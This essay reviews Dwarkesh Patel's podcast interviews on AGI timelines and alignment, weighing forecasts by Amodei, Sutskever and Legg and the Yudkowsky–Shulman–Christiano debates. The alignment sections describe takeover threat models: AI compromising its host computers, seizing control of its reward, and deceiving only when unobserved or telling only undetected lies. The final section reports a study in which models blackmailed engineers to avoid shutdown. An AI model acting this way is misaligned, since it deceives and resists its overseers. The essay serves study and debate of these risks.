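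None of this would prevent misuse. As Amodei said, a model that could take over the world by itself could also do it for a small group that controlled it. He described one institutional safeguard at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members would have experience in AI alignment, national security and philanthropy. Over time it would gain the power to appoint a majority of the company's board. Some investors didn't mind, while others worried that the trust might act against shareholders' interests. Patel asked whether the trust would control AGI if Anthropic built it. Amodei said that decisions on behalf of humanity would need a broader body with political legitimacy, and that nobody yet knew what it should look like.

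### The forecasts in late 2026

| Guest | Expectation in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | In two or three years, a model could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Correct |
| Amodei | Longer tasks would depend on reinforcement learning, without much more computation | Right about the method, probably wrong about the cost |
| Sutskever | Special training would make models better at reasoning in steps | Correct |
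| Sutskever | If AI had produced little economic value by 2030, the likeliest reason would be unreliability | Not yet due |
| Legg | A 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028 | Not yet due |
| Legg | The next landmark would be models that handle pictures and video as well as text | Partly correct |

Amodei's two to three years ended in August 2026. He set no formal test, but in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, Patel treated it as obvious that models were better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding. Amodei had also warned that such a model might not be able to take over AI research or change the economy much. A company's best researchers gain little from an average assistant, and customers take time to work out how to use a new tool. His warning was a good one, since Sutskever said in the same interview that AI's economic impact was far behind its test scores.

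Sutskever said in 2025 that companies seemed to be using more computation on reinforcement learning than on the original text training. He based this on what people said on Twitter, so the claim needs some caution, but his explanation is plausible. A model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, so it learns little from each attempt. Models did learn to handle pictures and video, which was Legg's landmark, but reinforcement learning has probably mattered more.

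Legg's AGI forecast is the oldest. He told Patel that he formed it around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and EDRM's *Shane Legg's Vision* (2023) also dates it to more than twenty years earlier. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would make it valuable to find algorithms that could use them. He also expected that in the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, which has happened.

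In a 2011 blog post, which Patel read out, Legg gave his forecast for AGI as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. Such a distribution has a long tail of late dates, so its median falls between the mode and the mean, at about 2027 if counted from 2011. That is a year earlier than the even odds by 2028 that he gave Patel. Few forecasts in the field have changed so little. But many people have guessed dates for AGI, and the guesses that still look good get most of the attention.

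Legg had once wanted a purely mathematical measure of intelligence, which would score an agent across every environment a computer could simulate and give simpler environments more weight. But how simple an environment is depends on the choice of computer, and there is no mathematical basis for that choice, so he settled on a human standard, the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He would give a system a very broad set of tests, then invite people to look for anything they could do and it couldn't. If they tried hard and found nothing, he would call the system AGI.

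Legg said in 2023 that models lacked episodic memory, which lets a person hear a name and remember it the next day. Models could use the text in their prompt and learn slowly from trillions of words in training, but they had no form of memory between the two. He thought the solution would probably require a new architecture. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), Patel said he had argued for a year and a half that lacking learning abilities like this makes models less productive.

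Legg later told the broadcaster Hannah Fry that he saw a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expected full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. His minimal version is close to what he called AGI in 2023, so he has not really loosened his definition. But his prediction that minimal AGI would come before exceptional achievements now looks doubtful, because AI has solved famous problems in mathematics but still cannot learn a job the way a new employee does.

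### Sutskever's return in 2025

Sutskever returned to the show on 25 November 2025. He had left OpenAI the year before and founded Safe Superintelligence, which had $3 billion in funding and no product. He divided the recent past into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He said companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But the supply of text was finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought a new age of research was starting, "just with big computers".

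He said the main problem was that models generalise far worse than people. He described a model that fixes one bug, introduces another, and then brings back the first when the user complains. He compared such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find. A second student, who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and probably has the better career.

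This was less of a reversal than it sounded. In 2023 he had said that the existing approach would go "really, really far" but was unlikely to be quite the form that AGI would take. He had also named unreliability as the most likely reason for disappointment, though he insisted that he did not expect any. By 2025 he was using a very similar argument to explain why businesses had gained so little from models with such high test scores. He had become less optimistic about extrapolation, since a model that generalises poorly can't reliably predict what an imaginary genius would say.

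His incentives had changed too. OpenAI had invested heavily in scaling, whereas Safe Superintelligence needed investors to believe that ideas could matter more than computing power. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent more on experiments in a year than Sutskever's company had raised in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies divided their computing power among many projects, and that his company had enough to show whether its ideas worked.

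He would not say what those ideas were, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". "Nobody listens to this podcast, Ilya," Patel said. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests instead that the company had no great ideas its rivals lacked and that secrecy hid this.

This time Sutskever gave a timeline. He expected a system that could learn as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. Three days after the interview he wrote that scaling would go on improving models but that something important would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) presents this as a retreat, though he had said much the same on the show. The advances of 2026 do not refute his view, because they have been greatest in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer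 and poor generalisation does the least harm.

### Patel changes his mind

Patel weighed all this, without seeing the private results, in *Will scaling work?*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast published on 26 December 2023. He wrote it as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic calculates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times as much data as seems to exist. The Believer expects models to generate their own data, notes that researchers at the big laboratories are confident of this, and quotes Amodei's refusal to explain why data would not be a problem. The Skeptic calls such confidence "vibes" from people with an emotional or financial interest.

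Patel gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the Skeptic was right about language models and anything like them. He also assumed that he would expect AGI sooner if he knew what the laboratories were hiding. That was a reasonable guess, but the laboratories' silence was weak evidence because companies don't usually publish their failures either.

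Patel grew more doubtful for a while. Show notes from the Limitless Podcast for a July 2025 interview list his estimate as a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2040. That December, in *What are we scaling?* (2025), he wondered why people who expected human-like AI soon were so enthusiastic about training models separately to use web browsers and Excel. Most of that work would be pointless if a model could soon learn on the job, as people do.

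On 13 November 2026, Patel announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

Mathematics had persuaded Patel more than anything else. In August 2023 he asked Amodei why models that had memorised so much had never made a discovery by connecting facts from different fields. Amodei had no full answer, but thought they were "just on the cusp" of doing so, especially in biology. In his essay Patel recalls asking this "only two years ago", though it was more than three. By the time he wrote the essay, AI had produced hundreds of important mathematical results, many by making such connections,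 and had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

Patel thinks AI research is even better suited to this way of working. Mathematicians want to understand things, so proofs are only part of what they want. Researchers in a laboratory mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they can find out by trying it. He argues that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of enquiry. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

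His other evidence comes largely from the companies. At OpenAI, the 10 per cent of researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The OpenAI figure measures how much its researchers use AI, not how much they discover with it, and both companies benefit from the impression the numbers give. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is better evidence because it came from outside the companies.

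The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can verify a finished proof quickly and cheaply. A new training method, however, may work in a small model but fail in a large one, and finding out can take weeks on expensive chips. Patel's guests still disagree about how much such obstacles matter. In the debate with Erdil that Patel released two weeks after his essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, more than twice Erdil's estimate.

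## Arguments about whether AI can be aligned: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano

If AI does speed up its own development, a lot depends on whether the resulting systems do what their makers want. In 2023 nobody had a system smarter than people to examine, so Yudkowsky, Shulman and Christiano argued from evolution, how training works and the small failures of existing models. Yudkowsky expected everyone to die, while Shulman thought humans would probably stay in control.

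### Yudkowsky's case for doom

Patel recorded the interview the day after TIME published Yudkowsky's article calling for a halt to large training runs. He asked what the point was, since governments were unlikely to agree. Yudkowsky had assumed the same, until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were more open to the idea. He did not think existing models were dangerous, and he gave better than even odds that GPT-5 would not end the world. But nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do, so he wanted to stop early. He did not expect a pause of a few years to solve alignment, but he hoped people would use the time to find ways of making humans smarter, so that they might eventually solve it.

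Yudkowsky's argument starts with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans only by how well they passed on their genes. For most of history, wanting food, sex and children helped them do that. Then people gained more options and invented ice cream and condoms, which satisfy those wants without helping to pass on genes. Yudkowsky expected the gap between what people want and what spreads their genes to widen. He thought many parents would agree to replace all of their children's DNA with a better material that carried none of the parents' genes, if it made the children healthier and cleverer. Patel said he would agree to it himself.

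Patel replied that most people still want children and have them, so the one example available is encouraging. Yudkowsky said this was only because nobody had made them the better offer yet. When Patel preferred to go by what has happened so far, Yudkowsky answered that by the same reasoning the calendar would never show 2024. But people know exactly why calendars change and know much less about why preferences do. Evolution shows that an optimising process can produce creatures whose aims differ from what it selected for, but the case for doom depends on that difference being very large, and evolution does not show how large it must be.

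Patel hoped that a model trained on human writing would at least start from something like human psychology. Yudkowsky compared such a model to an actor. It learns to predict everyone on the internet and to switch between them within a few words, which no human mind has to do, and an actor who can play every part need not share any character's motives. He thought the models of 2023 were too limited for this to matter much. But he argued that a model must be able to reflect and plan to predict people who do, and he did not trust it to use those abilities only to imitate them.

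Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more power, and Yudkowsky thought that very few aims, pursued as far as possible, would allow people to survive. Even a system whose goal actually was to predict text would do best in a universe that contained very predictable text and no humans.

Patel suggested having AI of about human ability work on alignment, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Yudkowsky thought alignment was an exception. A laboratory can test a protein structure that an AI proposes, but people can test a method for keeping a superintelligence safe only while the system is too weak to hurt them. The method might pass every test and then fail once the system is strong enough for failure to be fatal. He added that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano, even though both were human and honest. This argument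 is harder to answer than the one from evolution, because it doesn't depend on guessing what goals the system will have.

### Patel's reasons for hope

In a note accompanying the LessWrong post *Eliezer on the Lunar Society podcast*, Patel directed listeners to the section from 2:35:00 to 3:43:54 as the crux. In that section, Patel went through his reasons for putting the chance of doom below 50 per cent.

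Patel generally distrusted arguments from first principles that reach wild conclusions. Yudkowsky asked whether, in the long run, he expected a world of things that copy themselves, as plants and animals do, or one of intelligent things designing other intelligent things. Patel expected the second. Yudkowsky pointed out that this would transform everything Patel thought of as normal, so his scepticism ruled out something he already believed. Patel conceded the point but noted that this left open how and when the change would happen.

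Patel then suggested that alignment might be easier than people think, since civilisation had put so little effort into it. In response, Yudkowsky described training a model to recognise kindness and valid argument, using examples from good people, real and fictional. Developers could then use it to filter the training data, so that a new model learned mainly from humanity's better side and might become a real ally. He said this was close to what he had dreamed of in 2003. But he did not expect the companies to try it, and he doubted that money would help. He knew people with a billion dollars and had no idea how to turn that into good alignment research. He said later in the interview that the hard part is telling good work from bad.

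Patel argued that if AI's abilities grow gradually, there should be a period when it is about as capable as people, and they could keep it in check as they do powerful humans. Yudkowsky granted that this period might last a year, but asked what anyone would do in that year to avoid dying the year after.

Patel wondered whether progress might slow near human level, because the models learn from human text. Yudkowsky replied that some text is far too hard for humans to predict. The internet contains lists of hashes, codes that a computer can easily compute from a text but cannot feasibly reverse, each followed by the original text. Predicting the text from its hash would take superhuman ability, so the training task leaves room for improvement beyond human level. He accepted that a real model might still run out of useful data before it got that far.

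He would rather use near-human AI to enhance human brains than to solve alignment. He thought this had a better than 10 per cent chance of being technically feasible if done in just the right way. But he saw at most a 50 per cent chance that people would halt AI development and, if they did, at most a 50 per cent chance that they would have a plan for what came next.

Patel also doubted that an AI's aims would be like a random draw from all possible aims. He pointed out that spruce trees still exist even though humans became generally intelligent, so perhaps AI would leave room for humans. He put at least 10 per cent on a system that was sympathetic to human motives. Yudkowsky asked him to name one goal that human flourishing would serve best. Patel suggested an AI that kept people as people keep animals in a zoo, then took it back, because a zoo is not flourishing. Yudkowsky said Patel was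 choosing scenarios he liked, and an AI would have no reason to choose the same ones. He said a machine with a vague attachment to humans might prefer the humans of 50,000 years ago, or make people relive one day for ever.

Patel's last objection was that Yudkowsky's theory predicted extinction and nothing before it. He imagined an economist who was certain that a depression would destroy civilisation but could not forecast any smaller event on the way. Yudkowsky replied that the end is sometimes easier to predict than the path, just as one can expect a strong Go program to win without knowing its moves. He compared people who give even odds of a good outcome to someone who says, "either I'll win the lottery or I won't", and concludes that the chance of winning is 50 per cent. He argued that they should spread their uncertainty over everything a powerful system might want, as they would over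 all the lottery tickets, and that this leaves very little probability for outcomes that include people.

The result depends on what the forecaster spreads the probability over, as it does with Shulman's even spread over amounts of computation. Lottery tickets are equally likely to win because the organisers make them so, whereas developers choose a model's data and rewards and can discard versions they dislike. Yudkowsky may be right that this steers a model's aims far too weakly, but the lottery comparison is no evidence for that. He also admitted that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected from its method. His mixed record in predicting AI's progress is a reason to hold his view of the final outcome less confidently, though it does not refute that view.

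Early readers argued more about the format than about who had won. One LessWrong commenter wished Yudkowsky had spent the time on a complete paper with definitions and references. Another liked the idea of asking what to be uncertain over. The reader who shared the transcript with effective altruists had learned Yudkowsky's views faster from it than from his posts, but wanted to see him face more knowledgeable opponents, such as Tyler Cowen or the AI researcher Yann LeCun. These few comments are weak evidence of what most readers thought.

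### Shulman's more hopeful reply

Shulman was a more knowledgeable opponent, though he never debated Yudkowsky on the show. In the transcript *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), Patel introduces him as a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who kept such a low profile that this was only his second podcast. Shulman put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in four or one in five, and attributed an estimate of 95 per cent or more to Yudkowsky. So he took the danger seriously but thought ordinary effort had a good chance of preventing it.

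Shulman's first disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how good alignment has to be. Shulman argued that nobody needs to prove the first very capable systems would be safe with unlimited power. If they are about as trustworthy as a decent human, people can use them to help align their successors. Yudkowsky had called this the nightmare application because people cannot check the work. Shulman's answer depends on the early systems being honest enough that people do not have to check all of it.

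He also distinguished what training would produce if it went on forever from what it produces in practice. With endless training, a system that cared only about its reward would beat an honest one, because it would cheat whenever that scored higher. Real training stops long before that. A model that learns early to be honest may stay honest if it rarely meets cases where lying would score better. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that an actual model will behave like a perfect optimiser. The reply gets weaker as companies train for longer and as models get better at finding ways to cheat.

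Shulman emphasized experiments most. He said researchers could deliberately create models that deceive, then look for signs of deception in their internal workings, which might lead to something like a lie detector. He described takeovers in which AI systems would first compromise the computers they ran on, then make threats or deals with human allies. He also described oversight in which AI systems would check one another's work while people tested them for deception.

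In October, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked Christiano about lie detectors for AI. Christiano thought they were more likely than not to work, because interrogators could rewind an AI, question a million copies of it and examine its internal activity, which makes lying well very difficult. He made an exception for a system whose training had in effect selected it for skill at lying. A company may end up with such a system if it punishes every lie it catches, because the model could learn to tell only lies that go undetected.

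### Was RLHF a mistake?

Christiano described two ways in which training could produce a dangerous system. In one, the model learns to work out which actions will earn a high score, and eventually finds that it can score highest by seizing control of the scoring. In the other, the model has an unrelated goal and behaves well only while it thinks it is in training. He thought GPT-4 was roughly at the point where researchers could, with some help, produce weak examples of the first.

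He expected a takeover to follow a long period in which people understood less and less of what AI systems were doing for them. Companies and armies would rely on AI because their rivals did, so by the time something went visibly wrong, switching it off might mean losing a war. He thought a takeover had about an even chance of killing most people. An AI that had already won would have little reason to kill people and could keep them alive with a tiny share of its resources.

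RLHF, Christiano's best-known invention, addressed few of these dangers. It corrects simple failures, such as a model that continues a question with more questions because questions often appear together on the internet. It also made ChatGPT possible, which brought a lot of money into AI. Patel asked whether developing RLHF had been worthwhile.

Christiano said that any method for getting AI to do what people want, including RLHF, makes AI more useful and so adds to its other harms. An authoritarian government, for example, needs many people to carry out its orders, and obedient AI would reduce that need. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, though he was unsure, because it had also prompted governments to prepare. If AI had been a year less advanced in 2023, researchers might later have made up half of that year or more by working quickly through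 the ideas that had built up. He still judged that alignment work reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than enough to make up for speeding up AI. He also thought somebody else would have developed RLHF before long, since the idea was so simple.

That last point is convincing, but it limits the credit Christiano deserves as well as the blame, because if RLHF was bound to appear, his work mostly changed when it did.

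### Timelines and responsible scaling policies

Christiano put the chance of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. This was a much higher bar than the other guests used. He thought that to meet it by 2030, AI would have to be doing human jobs within three or four years of the interview.

Christiano doubted that anyone could tell from GPT-4 how much more scaling was necessary. He gave a model with 100,000 times the effective compute an even chance of being as smart as a person in the relevant ways and, if it was, about an even chance that companies could put it to work without much extra effort. Long tasks worried him most, because a model gets feedback on every word it predicts but perhaps only once on a month-long job. Sutskever gave much the same reason two years later. When Patel pressed Christiano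 on the arithmetic, he said it might imply 60 per cent by 2040 instead of 40, and that he did not know which figure he would endorse on reflection.

Because the dates were so uncertain, Christiano wanted companies to tie their precautions to what their models could do. He had been urging them to adopt responsible scaling policies. Such a policy lists the dangerous abilities a company will test for, the results that would count as a warning and the protections it will then put in place. If the company cannot put them in place, it pauses. Anthropic had just published such a policy, and Patel mentioned that Christiano was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

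Patel objected that this would slow down only the careful companies. Christiano accepted that they might have to compromise if others pressed ahead, but said that a written policy lets a company name the precautions a rival is leaving out, and gives regulators something to copy. Patel also worried that announcing a dangerous ability would encourage foreign governments to steal the model. Christiano answered that a company should tighten security before a model reached that level, and could publish its thresholds without saying which models it had.

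Patel then asked what would convince Christiano that a human-level system was safe to release. He wanted tests in which the AI had a chance to do serious harm and could not tell that the situation was artificial, though he expected models eventually to become too capable to be fooled this way. He also wanted researchers to try to create deception in the laboratory. They might train a model to pursue paperclips, teach it how training works, and then train it to collect apples. If it went back to paperclips whenever it believed training was over, they would have an example to study and could test possible cures. Nobody had yet done this convincingly, so the policies of 2023 could set conditions for a company to stop but not for it to continue safely.

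### Explaining why a model behaves well

Christiano's research was meant to help with that. He ran the Alignment Research Center, where four people worked full time on defining precisely what it means to explain a model's behaviour.

A model that never stabs anyone in training may have no wish to, or it may have noticed that people are watching. It behaves the same way in both cases, so even a million successful tests would not show which is true. An explanation would trace the good behaviour step by step through the model's internal workings. If the model behaves well partly because it concludes that people are watching, the explanation has to include that step. An automatic check could then raise an alarm if the step came out differently after release.

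The explanation might contain as many numbers as the model itself, and no human would have to understand it. Christiano compared it to a mathematical proof with looser rules. Each step follows from what is known about the network, but new information can overturn the conclusion. Developers would search for the explanation by computer while they trained the model, and he hoped that finding it would be about as hard as the training.

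This would not depend on the AI's honesty or on a human's ability to follow its reasoning, as asking an AI for a solution would, so it is a direct attempt to solve the checking problem Yudkowsky raised. Christiano thought complete success was unlikely. The automatic transcript prints his odds as "1020 percent", which presumably means 10 to 20. He said the team had no beautiful results yet, and that more people should work on ordinary interpretability than on his project.

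### How well alignment training generalises

By 2026 researchers could test part of the disagreement on real models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, returned to an earlier Anthropic study in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid shutdown. Training older Claude models directly on similar cases improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut their own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

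The results partly support both sides. Yudkowsky had told Patel that if you pay people for high marks in a carpentry test, they will learn to pass the test and be worse at carpentry. Direct training on the dilemmas had a similar result. But the stories resemble the plan he had described as his old dream, and they helped somewhat. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *How Anthropic aligns its models*, the blackmail came from the original training on text, not from faulty rewards later. That complicates Patel's hope that human writing would give models a good start, since it seems to have given them bad habits as well. None of these tests covers the case Yudkowsky cared about most, a system whose work people can no longer judge.
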